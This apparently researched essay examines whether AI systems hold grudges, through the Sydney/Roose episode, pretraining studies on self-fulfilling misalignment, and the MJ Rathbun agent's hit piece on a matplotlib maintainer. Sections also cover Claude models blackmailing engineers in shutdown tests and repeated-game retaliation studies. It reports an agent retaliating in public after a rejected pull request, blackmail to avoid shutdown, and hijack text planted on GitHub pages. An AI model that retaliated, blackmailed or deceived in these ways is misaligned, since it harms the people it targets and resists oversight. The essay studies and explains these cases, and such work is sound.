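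People had been making similar accusations since the week of the column. Pirate Wires (2023), a technology publication, called the published conversation "dishonest in its framing and execution" and treated it as a prime example of AI hysteria. The technology critic Paris Marx wrote a mock interview, identified as invented in a note at the end, in which "Sydney Bing" is asked how it feels about articles like Roose's. Sydney complains of "misleading portrayals" and brings up Roose's earlier enthusiasm for cryptocurrency, and Marx says that Roose seemed to be hoping the chatbot would go off the rails. Nobody has shown that Llama 3's training text included this piece, but it has nearly the same form as the later exchange, with a question about the chatbot's feelings followed by the chatbot's criticism of Roose.

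The human critics weaken the argument for gossip between chatbots and support Bjarnason, as does research on how models treat groups of people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that models take many biases from their training text. For example, C4, a large collection of web text, tends to discuss Arab individuals more negatively, and models trained on it reflect this. A columnist's bad press could reach a model in the same way.

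Llama 3's complaint is harder to explain as copying. Pirate Wires and Marx objected that Roose had misled his readers, but Llama 3's complaint was about what he had done to Sydney. Some of that could have come from Bing Chat fans who were upset when Microsoft restricted it. But the model may have combined separate things it had learned. According to news reports, Roose's article came before the end of Sydney, and many machines in science fiction resent the people who shut them down. A model answering as an AI with feelings could put the two together even if nobody had written that accusation and the model perceived no threat to itself.

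Bjarnason's reading is therefore the better starting point, because it assumes only a process that is known to occur. Roose was right that the association with Sydney could matter, but there is no reason in the replies to think that the models were protecting themselves, and Llama 3 had lost nothing because of his column.

### Training on stories about hostile AI

If models pick up a resentful character from stories, changing the stories should change how the models behave. Researchers use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the more general worry that text predicting AI will turn against people may help make it do so. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing four language models that differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on.

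Each of the four models had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The researchers trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or described evil machines, roughly 9 per cent of the main training text. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic news articles, research papers, film plots and other documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The synthetic documents for one model showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, while those for the other showed them behaving well.

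The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a harmful one that would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or preserve its own goals. They based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and had written synthetic documents about similar situations. The other 1,503 scenarios were based on textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Training text | Harmful choices, article scenarios | Harmful choices, textbook scenarios |
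|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The stories of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios the documents had not covered. The evidence that hostile stories do damage is weaker. Adding them raised the rate of harmful choices by only six points, and did not raise it at all on the textbook scenarios. Each question had two options, so guessing would give about 50 per cent, and a score of 51 per cent looks more like guessing than a preference for harm. Removing text about AI had a clearer benefit, but the filter removed neutral discussion along with the hostile stories, so the result does not show that the stories were the cause.

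All four models then received the same further training to become assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the one trained on stories about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra hostile stories did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. However, when they added hostile documents only late in the initial training, the increase in harmful choices persisted. The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers trained each version only once because of the cost.

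Anthropic has reported related results for much larger models. In fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspected that the models had treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters usually do. In a similar test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 did behave worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on invented stories about admirable AI. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

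Anthropic was more confident about the cause in its public summary, a post quoted by Euronews (2026), where it blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiment doesn't establish that, because good stories could improve a model that had gone wrong for some other reason. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, had reported science fiction as the proven cause and published a correction on 3 October 2026. The site also warned that later Claude models may have read about the blackmail test during training, which makes their near-perfect scores harder to interpret.

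Both studies show that stories can affect how a model behaves when it plays an AI, which is one part of the explanation for Llama 3's reply. Neither included questions about a named person, so they don't show that a model will single out an individual because news reports connect that person with the end of a chatbot. Researchers could test this by inventing a columnist and training one copy of a model on neutral reports that her article led a company to shut down its chatbot, and another copy on the same reports plus angry comments about her. If the first copy was hostile to her, that would support Roose's account of the association. If only the second copy was hostile, Bjarnason would be right that the models repeat what people write.

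### What it cost Roose

None of the replies that Roose reported threatened him, but they disparaged him to other people, possibly because of his column. If the column was the cause, that would count as retaliation in the limited sense that he was worse off for something he had published, even if no system aimed at that result. Krueger and Osler point out that an employer who consulted a chatbot about him might have hesitated to hire him, but they give no example of this happening.

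A chatbot can do this kind of damage even when it has no record of the person offending it. Krueger and Osler also describe how ChatGPT falsely claimed that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery and that the legal scholar Jonathan Turley had been accused of sexual harassment. Roose had the advantage of readers who told him what the chatbots were writing and a newspaper column in which to answer.

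Roose has since published *The AGI Chronicles*, a book about the companies building AGI, and he co-hosts a podcast about AI. In his February 2024 column, he regretted that the reaction to his Sydney story had made chatbots so dull, but he still thought Microsoft had been right to restrict Sydney.

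## The agent that attacked a software maintainer, 2026

In February 2026, an agent with its own blog wrote an attack on a named software maintainer, posted it online and sent him the link. Bing Chat's and Llama 3's writing about their critics had reached the public only when users copied it.

The target was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project's code. Shambaugh described the incident in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, which share the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and gave its side on its own blog. Its operator later came forward anonymously.

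### The refusal and the attack

On 10 February, Rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib to make it faster. It submitted the change on the code-hosting site GitHub as a pull request, which a project's maintainers can accept or close. The change replaced one function for joining arrays of numbers with quicker alternatives. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026) recounts that the agent's first attempt replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files and failed the project's automatic tests almost immediately, because the alternatives handle some arrays differently. The agent cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. It blamed its own method for the failure and listed waiting for a review as its next step.

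Shambaugh closed the pull request and considered doing so routine. People using coding agents had been sending matplotlib and other projects a surge of poor contributions, so matplotlib's maintainers required a human to show that they understood any new code. They had also reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh wrote in his second post that he had found the possible speed-up himself, and had spent longer describing and measuring it than he would have spent making the change. He wanted a new programmer to learn from doing it, and he thought that effort was wasted on an AI agent.

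The agent then looked into Shambaugh. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) lists the commands it used, under the label "Research the target". It fetched his GitHub profile and searched his contributions to matplotlib, finding at least seven accepted changes that improved performance, including one that made some code 25 per cent faster. By the agent's measurements, its own change cut a running time by 36 per cent, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, and the agent concluded that Shambaugh was a hypocrite.

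The agent published the attack on 11 February under the title *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*. In about 1,100 words, it claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by an AI's work, was insecure, and was protecting his "little fiefdom". It called the refusal prejudice. Shambaugh objected that the agent had invented details, ignored the context, and searched the web for personal information to argue that he was "better than this". The agent also posted a link to the attack on the closed pull request, then deleted that comment and posted another because the address was wrong.

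Some of what the agent wrote was accurate. Shambaugh had made similar improvements himself, and he had rejected this one without reviewing the code because an AI agent had submitted it. But he was following the project's policy on AI contributions, which explains his decision without the agent's theory that he was insecure.

In *Two Hours of War*, the agent described its post as a counterattack and said it had learned that gatekeeping was real, that "Research is weaponizable", that blog posts leave a permanent record of bad behaviour, and that it should "Fight back". Its plans included watching whether Shambaugh responded or doubled down, possibly appealing to the other maintainers, and documenting future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

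Shambaugh told the agent on the pull request that publicly accusing a maintainer of prejudice was a wholly inappropriate response, and that it could have left a comment asking for an explanation. He said such an attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, but he would hold off to see how an unprecedented situation developed. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. It continued to offer code to other projects and blog about its work.

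### How the agent worked

Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, the software whose memory files are described in the first section. In extracts published by The Shamblog, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, which kept it away from the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

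The operator told the agent to set up scheduled tasks, which started sessions at intervals without a message from anyone. In these sessions the agent checked GitHub for mentions of its name, looked for projects to work on, submitted code and replied to comments. The operator also told it to build a website and blog often, because reading the blog was easier than receiving messages.

This arrangement probably brought the refusal to the agent's attention. A scheduled task would have found Shambaugh's comment and placed it in the context window along with the agent's standing instructions, which included responding to comments and writing about its work on GitHub. The agent used GitHub's command-line tool for the pull request, the comments and the blog, so it needed no extra permission to publish an attack.

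The operator claims that most of their messages to the agent were five to ten words long, such as "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". If the agent followed this instruction, it would not have shown anyone a draft of the attack.

### The personality file

Every OpenClaw agent has a file called SOUL.md that describes its character. OpenClaw inserts the file into the agent's hidden instructions on each turn. According to Rathbun's copy, the agent woke up fresh each session, its files were its memory, and it should read and update them. The agent could therefore rewrite the description of its character, although it had instructions to tell the user when it did.

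Several lines in the version that the operator released could have encouraged the attack.

| Line in the file | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | Treated the refusal of its code as an injustice |
| "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." | Described its post as a counterattack |
| "Check the context. Search for it." | Searched Shambaugh's contributions and the web |
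| "Call things out." | Accused him by name of hypocrisy |
| "Champion Free Speech." | Published the accusation and sent him the link |
| "Everything else is fair game." | Used public information about him against him |

In the file, the last line in the table came after the "only real rule", which was not to be an asshole or leak private information. The agent broke at least the first half of that rule. It also ignored "Charm over cruelty" and an order to be brief. Its post of 10 February reads like an ordinary programming tutorial, with none of the swearing that the file encouraged. The file evidently did not determine everything the agent wrote, so it cannot fully explain the attack.

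Some of these lines also make more sense as advice for talking to the operator. After "Call things out", the file says the agent will speak up if "you're about to do something dumb", which would help a programmer about to make a mistake. Rathbun applied the same bluntness to a stranger in public. OpenClaw's guide to writing personality files warns that an agent's tone should suit any public replies, but it also gives "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad rule, because such rules make an agent bland. The operator's only rebuke to Rathbun after the attack was "you should act more professional".

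Rathbun's file also lacked some cautions that OpenClaw supplies by default. The July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* included instructions to be careful with anything public and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. If the February template had the same lines, either the operator or the agent had removed them. A newer version instructs agents to check before "public or outbound actions nobody asked for", which would cover an attack like Rathbun's.

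Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to misbehave often takes a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt meant to defeat its safety training, but this file was in plain English and didn't tell the agent to harm anyone. Theahura, a blogger he quotes, suspected that the lines about being a god and championing free speech contributed to the attack, but called the set-up "very tame". Someone could test whether they did by giving a model the file and Shambaugh's refusal, then removing one line at a time. But the result might depend on the model, and Rathbun used several.

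Shambaugh could not establish who had written the combative lines. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file or changed, and said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agent might have picked up ideas there and edited the file itself. But the free-speech line misspells "amendment", and the line about being a god has "Your" for "You're". Language models seldom make such mistakes, so a person probably typed both lines. The operator also had a reason to play down any role in writing them, since a person who tells an agent that it is a god and must never back down bears more of the blame for what it does.

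### Who decided to attack

Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had written and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human had posed as an agent.

Shambaugh's best evidence against a human impostor is the account's activity on GitHub. He reconstructed it with a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had shown him. As he reported on The Shamblog, the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours into this run. The agent also researched him and wrote two posts of around a thousand words faster than a person could have by hand. Shambaugh still allowed a 5 per cent chance of a human impostor, partly because an early study from Tsinghua University had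 estimated that 54 per cent of activity on Moltbook came from humans pretending to be bots.

The 59 hours are much weaker evidence of whether the operator ordered the attack, because an agent can run for days without help and still receive one message telling it to retaliate. The posts had typical features of AI writing, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. These details suggest that software wrote the attack, but they can't show who wanted it written.

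Shambaugh relied on weaker evidence that nobody had directed the agent to attack him. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and came forward when staying silent would have been easy. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which a troll would have had little reason to arrange. The attack stayed online after the apology, which suggested that nobody was supervising the blog. Nobody had much reason to expect the post to attract attention, either.

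Shambaugh also noted that the personality file in the operator's statement matched the one in a later post by the agent, apart from a few missing lines at the end. The match is weak evidence, because the operator controlled the agent and could have supplied both copies. In another comment, the agent claimed that its operator's advice not to waste time arguing with maintainers came only after the attack. But it also claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against reading much into the comment.

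Sceptics argued that outsiders couldn't know how independent the agent had been. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on *Malicious AI* (2026) by the security writer Bruce Schneier, pointed out that nobody could call it autonomous without seeing the prompt. Willison (2026) noted that an operator could easily prompt a bot to make such an attack. Évelyne, a reader of The Shamblog, thought the attack differed too much in tone from the agent's other posts. She suggested the operator had been playing a character through the agent and felt hurt when Shambaugh rejected it for being an AI.

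Another reader, ag, disputed Shambaugh's claim that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write such a piece. ag argued that a person who wanted one would ask for an emotional response to discrimination rather than a smear. This is a good objection, because such a request could have produced much the same post. Évelyne's argument from tone is less convincing, because on 10 February the agent had only a failed test to write about, and a file with instructions to resist bullying would have had more effect once a person turned it down.

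Shambaugh did not have the agent's logs or the operator's messages, which would settle the matter. The operator remained anonymous, kept the agent running for six days after the attack and never explained why. In the denial, as The Shamblog reproduced it, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably leaving out a "not". Someone also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, so there was money to be made from the publicity, though Shambaugh thought unconnected opportunists were more likely to be responsible.

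The agent probably acted without a direct order, but the 75 per cent figure is Shambaugh's judgement and depends heavily on an anonymous person's word. In a later interview, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he called the operator's hands-off account "more probable than not". The AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026) belongs to an entry whose title says the agent "allegedly" published the attack.

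Shambaugh argued that whether the operator or the agent started the attack makes little difference to potential victims, since harassment that takes so little effort is dangerous either way. The distinction does matter for predicting how agents will behave. If the operator ordered the attack, a person used a tool to retaliate, but if the agent chose it, other operators could see the same behaviour from agents they had only asked to fix bugs.

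### Whether the agent held a grudge

A grudge usually means lasting resentment, but the attack required no lasting memory. It came within hours of the refusal, which the agent could read on the pull request, and Shambaugh's past contributions were on GitHub. The agent could have retrieved all of this into its context window even if it had kept no notes about him. The attack was still retaliation, and the record of the refusal counted as a grievance for those few hours.

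The agent could have carried the dispute into later sessions through its files. According to a March 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Memory*, an agent starts each session by reading only the daily notes from today and yesterday. If Rathbun made a note about Shambaugh on 11 February, it would have loaded automatically that day and the next. From 13 February, the agent would have had to search for the note, unless it had copied it into its long-term file. Before compressing a long session, OpenClaw also reminds the agent to save anything important, so Rathbun may have had several chances to do so during its 59 hours of activity.

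The blog was another form of memory that definitely held a record of the dispute. The agent could reread *Two Hours of War* at any time and find its plan to watch for Shambaugh's response. The operator kept switching models, so the model weights were not a practical place to store a grudge. A new model would have known about Shambaugh only from the files, the blog or GitHub.

The personality file the operator released does not mention Shambaugh or matplotlib. It describes an agent ready to push back against anyone, so it would have applied equally to a different maintainer. It is not known whether the daily notes or the long-term file mentioned him.

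The agent's later behavior also gives little support to the word "grudge". It apologized during the same 59 hours, and Shambaugh reported no further attack. He had not reopened the pull request, so an agent playing either tit-for-tat or grim trigger would have stayed hostile. Criticism from other people or the operator's five-word rebuke may have prompted the apology.

However, the agent had little chance to show a lasting grievance. It went inactive on GitHub about a week after the attack, after Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut it down. He describes no later encounter with it. A fair test would have compared the agent's responses to the same criticism of its code from Shambaugh and from a maintainer it had never met, with and without its notes. The plans in its second post are the best evidence that it might have treated him differently.

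### What the attack achieved

The agent attacked without warning, so Shambaugh had received no threat when he closed the pull request. The agent published everything it had found and kept nothing back to bargain with, so its post was not blackmail in the sense used here. Shambaugh used the word "blackmail" for a wider danger, citing Anthropic's tests in which models had blackmailed people. The link on the pull request still pressured him, in front of other contributors, to reverse his decision.

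Shambaugh did not reverse his decision. The maintainers discussed the speed-up further and decided that it was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone. A reader, John, replied that Shambaugh could have avoided the quarrel by rejecting the change on those grounds, and that a human contributor would also have been annoyed at the wasted effort. Another reader, Iori, answered that a human could at least have learned from the feedback.

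The attack did not change the policy either. Shambaugh defended the human requirement in his second post and announced no exception to it. On the pull request, he had written that the maintainers were constantly reassessing the balance and that their policies would adapt as AI improved, but he asked agents to stay out of the discussion. He made a small concession by not banning Rathbun, and gave curiosity as his reason.

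The attack harmed him. He had the impression that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its blog instead of to his account or the full discussion. Some of those commenters may just have disagreed with the policy. He also spent hours on the first day writing a reply, which not every target could have done. He already knew how such agents worked, had removed his personal details from data brokers, and understood that the post did not come from an obsessive person who might hurt him.

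Ars Technica then published an article about the incident with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. He guessed that a reporter had tried to use a chatbot to read his blog, which blocks AI tools, and that it made up the quotations when it couldn't open the page. If so, the block could also mean that chatbots find the accusation on the agent's blog but not his answer to it.

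Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research the incident, and many of them broke off the conversation, which he attributed to their safety filters. Two readers said Claude had instead stopped because people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a piece of text that makes the model stop. One of them said the pages also contained many attempts to hijack any bot that read them.

### Other agents and other targets

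Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind by an agent acting outside a test. Agents had already bothered people without being hostile or punishing anyone. Willison compared the case with AI Village, a public experiment whose agents sent unwanted messages in December 2025. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes Mira, an assistant at a research group, which at first emailed everyone in the lab until somebody told it to stop.

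People can also use bots to pursue their own grievances. A reader calling herself Miss Kitty told The Shamblog that a stalker had programmed 300 bots with her personal information to insult her, and that she had closed entire accounts as a result. Nobody has confirmed this, and she doesn't say whether the bots were agents or simpler programs. If her story is true, the harassment changed her behaviour in a way that Rathbun's single post did not change Shambaugh's.

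It is unclear how often agents do this. On Mastodon, a social network, Matias (2026) linked to Shambaugh's story and asked whether anyone was collecting examples. He expected both deliberate and accidental harassment by agents to become more common.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an agent had used false identities to pressure a maintainer during a test. A maintainer facing several invented people might think the project's users had turned against him, whereas Shambaugh could see he was dealing with a single critic because Rathbun attacked under one name.

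## Experiments with long-memory agents in repeated games

Rathbun went offline before anyone could see how it would treat Shambaugh at a second meeting. Researchers can study hundreds of meetings between the same AI agents by having them play repeated games and controlling how much each agent remembers. In most of these games, the agents can only cooperate or defect. They cannot talk, so they cannot make threats, but they can retaliate by defecting against a partner that defected earlier.

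### Why memory can keep two players honest

*Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* points out that players who remember nothing can use only rules that ignore the past, such as cooperating in half of all rounds. Anyone can cheat such a player without losing anything later.

Consider a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs that researchers often use. Both players get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. After each round there is a probability δ that the game goes on. Suppose one player uses grim trigger, which answers a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game. If the other player always cooperates, that player can expect a total of

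3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets 5 points, then 1 point in each later round, because both will defect from then on:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to 4δ ≥ 2, so δ must be at least one half. The defector gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later round. When δ is one half, there is one later round on average, so the gain equals the expected loss.

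The threat is also believable. Once both players expect defection, cooperating alone earns 0 points and defecting earns 1, so the punisher has no reason to relent. Tit-for-tat requires a higher δ because a player can cheat once, then restore cooperation by cooperating through one round of punishment. That earns 5 and then 0 points instead of 3 and 3, so cheating gains nothing only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, which means δ must be at least two thirds.

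In the evolutionary models in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, perfect memory also leads to more cooperation than limited memory does, especially when cooperation brings a large benefit.

### What a mistake costs

The calculation above assumes that nobody defects by accident. Suppose instead that two grim-trigger players each defect by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds. The probability that neither makes a mistake in a given round is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. Over 50 rounds it is 0.9801⁵⁰, or about 37 per cent, and over 500 rounds it is about 1 in 23,000. After the first mistake, each player earns about 1 point a round instead of 3.

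A much shorter punishment, in which both players defect for two rounds after any defection and then cooperate again, deters cheating almost as well. A player who cheats gains 2 points at once and loses 2 points in each of the next two rounds, so cheating brings no net gain if δ + δ² ≥ 1. This requires a δ of at least about 0.62, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger. With the same 1 per cent rate of mistakes, the players cooperate in about 94 per cent of rounds, however long the game lasts. They need to see only the last two rounds to follow the rule.

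This works only if both players accept the two rounds as a punishment. If each treats the other's retaliation as a new offence, they will keep punishing each other. Forgetting the original mistake will not help them, because the record will always contain a more recent defection.

### Seven models and up to 80 rounds of history

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested AI agents' memory over far longer games than earlier studies had used. They had two or three copies of the same model play together for up to 500 rounds, using seven models from Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Before each choice, an agent read the rules and a log of everyone's moves and points in recent rounds. The researchers told agents that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round, and instructed them to aim for the highest long-run total and write out their reasoning before choosing.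 The log covered the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and the researchers ran each combination three times.

One of the four games was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0, so the threshold for grim trigger is again one half. Without the 500-round limit, a 99 per cent chance of another round would give a player facing grim trigger an expected 20,000 points for always cooperating and 10,200 for always defecting.

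The other games give players different incentives to act selfishly. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name an amount from 2 to 5. If the amounts match, both receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower amount, but the player who named it gains 2 and the other loses 2, so each has a reason to undercut the other. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put a point into a pot, which is multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. In the trust game, two players get 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, but the player in one role can get 20 by betraying the other, who gets nothing.

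| Model | Game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Prisoner's dilemma | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Trust game | 3.4% | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Public goods | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Trust game | 0.2% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
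| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Traveler's dilemma | 25.9% | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Trust game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |

The table gives the share of cooperative choices in selected settings. As theory predicts, agents with no history often cooperated little. None of the seven models cooperated more than 15 per cent of the time in the trust game, and only Mistral-7B exceeded 12 per cent in the public goods game. With one round of history, every model cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. One round was not always enough in other games. Gemma-3-12B almost never cooperated in the public goods and trust games with one round of history, but with two rounds it cooperated 74 and 51 per cent of the time.

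Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 92.1 per cent with two rounds of history to 36.2 per cent with five and 20.6 per cent with 80. Agents also earned less as cooperation fell. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B's average earnings dropped from 8.59 points a round to 5.19.

In 15 of these 18 settings, cooperation was more than 20 percentage points lower with 80 rounds of history than with two. In the other three, all of which involved Mistral-7B, it was only 3 to 12 points lower.

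Liu and colleagues call the remaining ten settings "memory immune" because cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more, although Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell to 90 per cent in the trust game with ten rounds of history. Half of the ten were in the prisoner's dilemma, where five of the seven models almost always cooperated once they had any history. This is encouraging about how the models behave when everything is going well, but it is little evidence about forgiveness, because in most of those games nobody defected and even an 80-round log contained no grievance. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma but only 7.3 per cent of the time in the trust game with the same history length.

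### Why cooperation fell

Liu and colleagues argue that randomness in the models' choices eventually produces a defection, and the partner retaliates. Both moves soon drop out of the context window when it holds only two rounds of history, but with 80 rounds they remain there alongside every later retaliation, and the model tends to continue the pattern. The researchers tested this explanation in several ways.

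One experiment paired "forgivers", agents that saw two rounds of past play, with "grudge-holders", agents that saw 80. In the trust game, the grudge-holder cooperated less than the forgiver with all five models tested. The gap was widest for Llama-4-Scout-17B, where the forgiver cooperated 32 per cent of the time and the grudge-holder 4 per cent. With four of the five models, forgivers cooperated less with grudge-holders than with each other. The forgiver was always Player 1, and the trust game pays its two roles differently, so part of the gap between forgivers and grudge-holders could come from the role.

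The public goods game treats all players alike and gives a fairer comparison. When one forgiver played with two grudge-holders, GPT-OSS-20B's forgiver contributed 38 per cent of the time and its grudge-holders 5 per cent. The gap was 22 percentage points for Mistral-7B and almost zero for the two Llama models. Llama-4-Scout-17B did better in mixed groups than in groups of only forgivers. A grudge-holder can therefore make a group do worse, but does not always.

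In another experiment, on the trust game, the researchers kept the log at 80 rounds but replaced all except the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate rose from 7 to 97 per cent and Gemma-3-12B's from 10 to 84, but GPT-OSS-20B's rose only to 36. The prompt was as long as before, so a long log is not harmful in itself. All five models also cooperated more with the invented log than with a genuine two-round history, which suggests that a long log helps when it shows cooperation. The benefit faded as the researchers restored real rounds, and with 40 of them Gemma-3-12B's rate was back to 11 per cent.

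Written reasoning reduced the agents' cooperation in many settings. In the trust game with 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9 per cent of the time when it reasoned first and 100 per cent of the time when told to choose without explaining. This was the largest difference the researchers found. Across all 28 settings at that history length, removing the reasoning raised cooperation in 17, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in seven. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation in the public goods game fell from 53 per cent with reasoning to zero without it. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still collapsed when it was told not to explain its choice, so written reasoning cannot be the only cause.

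Where cooperation lasted, the agents used more words about the future and mutual benefit in their written reasoning, and fewer about risk and past patterns. To test whether such reasoning affected cooperation, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 passages of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation then rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent in that game, from 35 to 100 in the trust game and from 17 to 96 in the traveler's dilemma.

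The training carried over to games Mistral-7B had not practised, which supports the idea that looking ahead protects cooperation. But 98 per cent of the forward-looking passages ended in a cooperative choice, although the researchers had not selected them for that, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate whatever its partner does. A test against a partner that always defects would distinguish these explanations. The difference matters because a player who cooperates unconditionally gives its partners no reason to be honest.

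### Grudges without hostile language

Liu and colleagues checked the written reasoning of five models for cooperative words such as "trust", "mutual" and "forgive", and defensive words such as "betray", "punish" and "risk". As the history grew from two rounds to 80, cooperative words became rarer in all five models, by 57 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B. Defensive words became slightly rarer in four models and 7 per cent more common in the fifth, Llama-4-Scout-17B, so the word "grudge-holder" may wrongly suggest an agent that grows angrier as it remembers more.

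The individual passages show equally little emotion. In round 256 of a trust game, Gemma-3-12B decided to keep defecting to secure "the consistent 4-point payoff" and saw no reason to change. In round 500 of a public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B only copied the previous round's result and defected again. "Grudge" is a fair description of this behavior, since an old defection kept the agents from cooperating, but their reasoning contains little resentment.

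Counting words is crude because a sentence that dismisses a risk counts the same as one that dwells on it. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what determined its choice. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) uses a finer method, estimating after every sentence how strongly a model expects its opponent to cooperate and how likely the model is to defect. Applying this method to long logs could show whether an old defection changes the model's expectations or only its responses.

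### How far the results reach

Liu and colleagues used only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the newest date from 2025. They ran each setting three times, which is few given how much the results varied. In the traveler's dilemma with 20 rounds of history, Gemma-3-12B averaged 69 per cent cooperation with a standard deviation of 41 points.

The agents played only against copies of their own model, even in the pairs with unequal memories. Two copies are likely to misread a situation in the same way, which could make cooperation more likely to collapse or, if both lean towards cooperation, hide a collapse. No people took part. The players could not apologise, explain a mistake or give a warning, as people usually do to stop a quarrel. The agents read an exact list of moves, whereas a commercial assistant's persistent memory usually contains summaries that could drop a minor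 offence or make it look worse.

### GPT-4 after a single defection

An AI agent can be unforgiving even when its record of past play is much shorter. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a simple program that defected only in the first round. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine. It remained unforgiving when the researchers relabelled the choices, changed points into dollars or put the game into a story.

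The researchers told GPT-4 that the game would last ten rounds, which makes defecting the correct choice for a selfish player. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players should defect there. Cooperation in the ninth round then earns no reward in the tenth, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. But this reasoning does not seem to explain why GPT-4 defected, because its behaviour did not change in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance of another round. GPT-4 punished defection as grim trigger does, but it did not respond to the prospect of future rounds, which is what makes that strategy worthwhile.

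The researchers also told GPT-4 in advance that its opponent would defect once and then cooperate. GPT-4 still defected in every round, which earned it the most points, so misreading the opponent cannot explain its behaviour. It began to cooperate again when they added one sentence to the prompt saying that the other player sometimes made mistakes, so its defection was not a fixed trait. In the preprint by Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), it did so from the third round. People also forgive more readily when they know that others can make mistakes.

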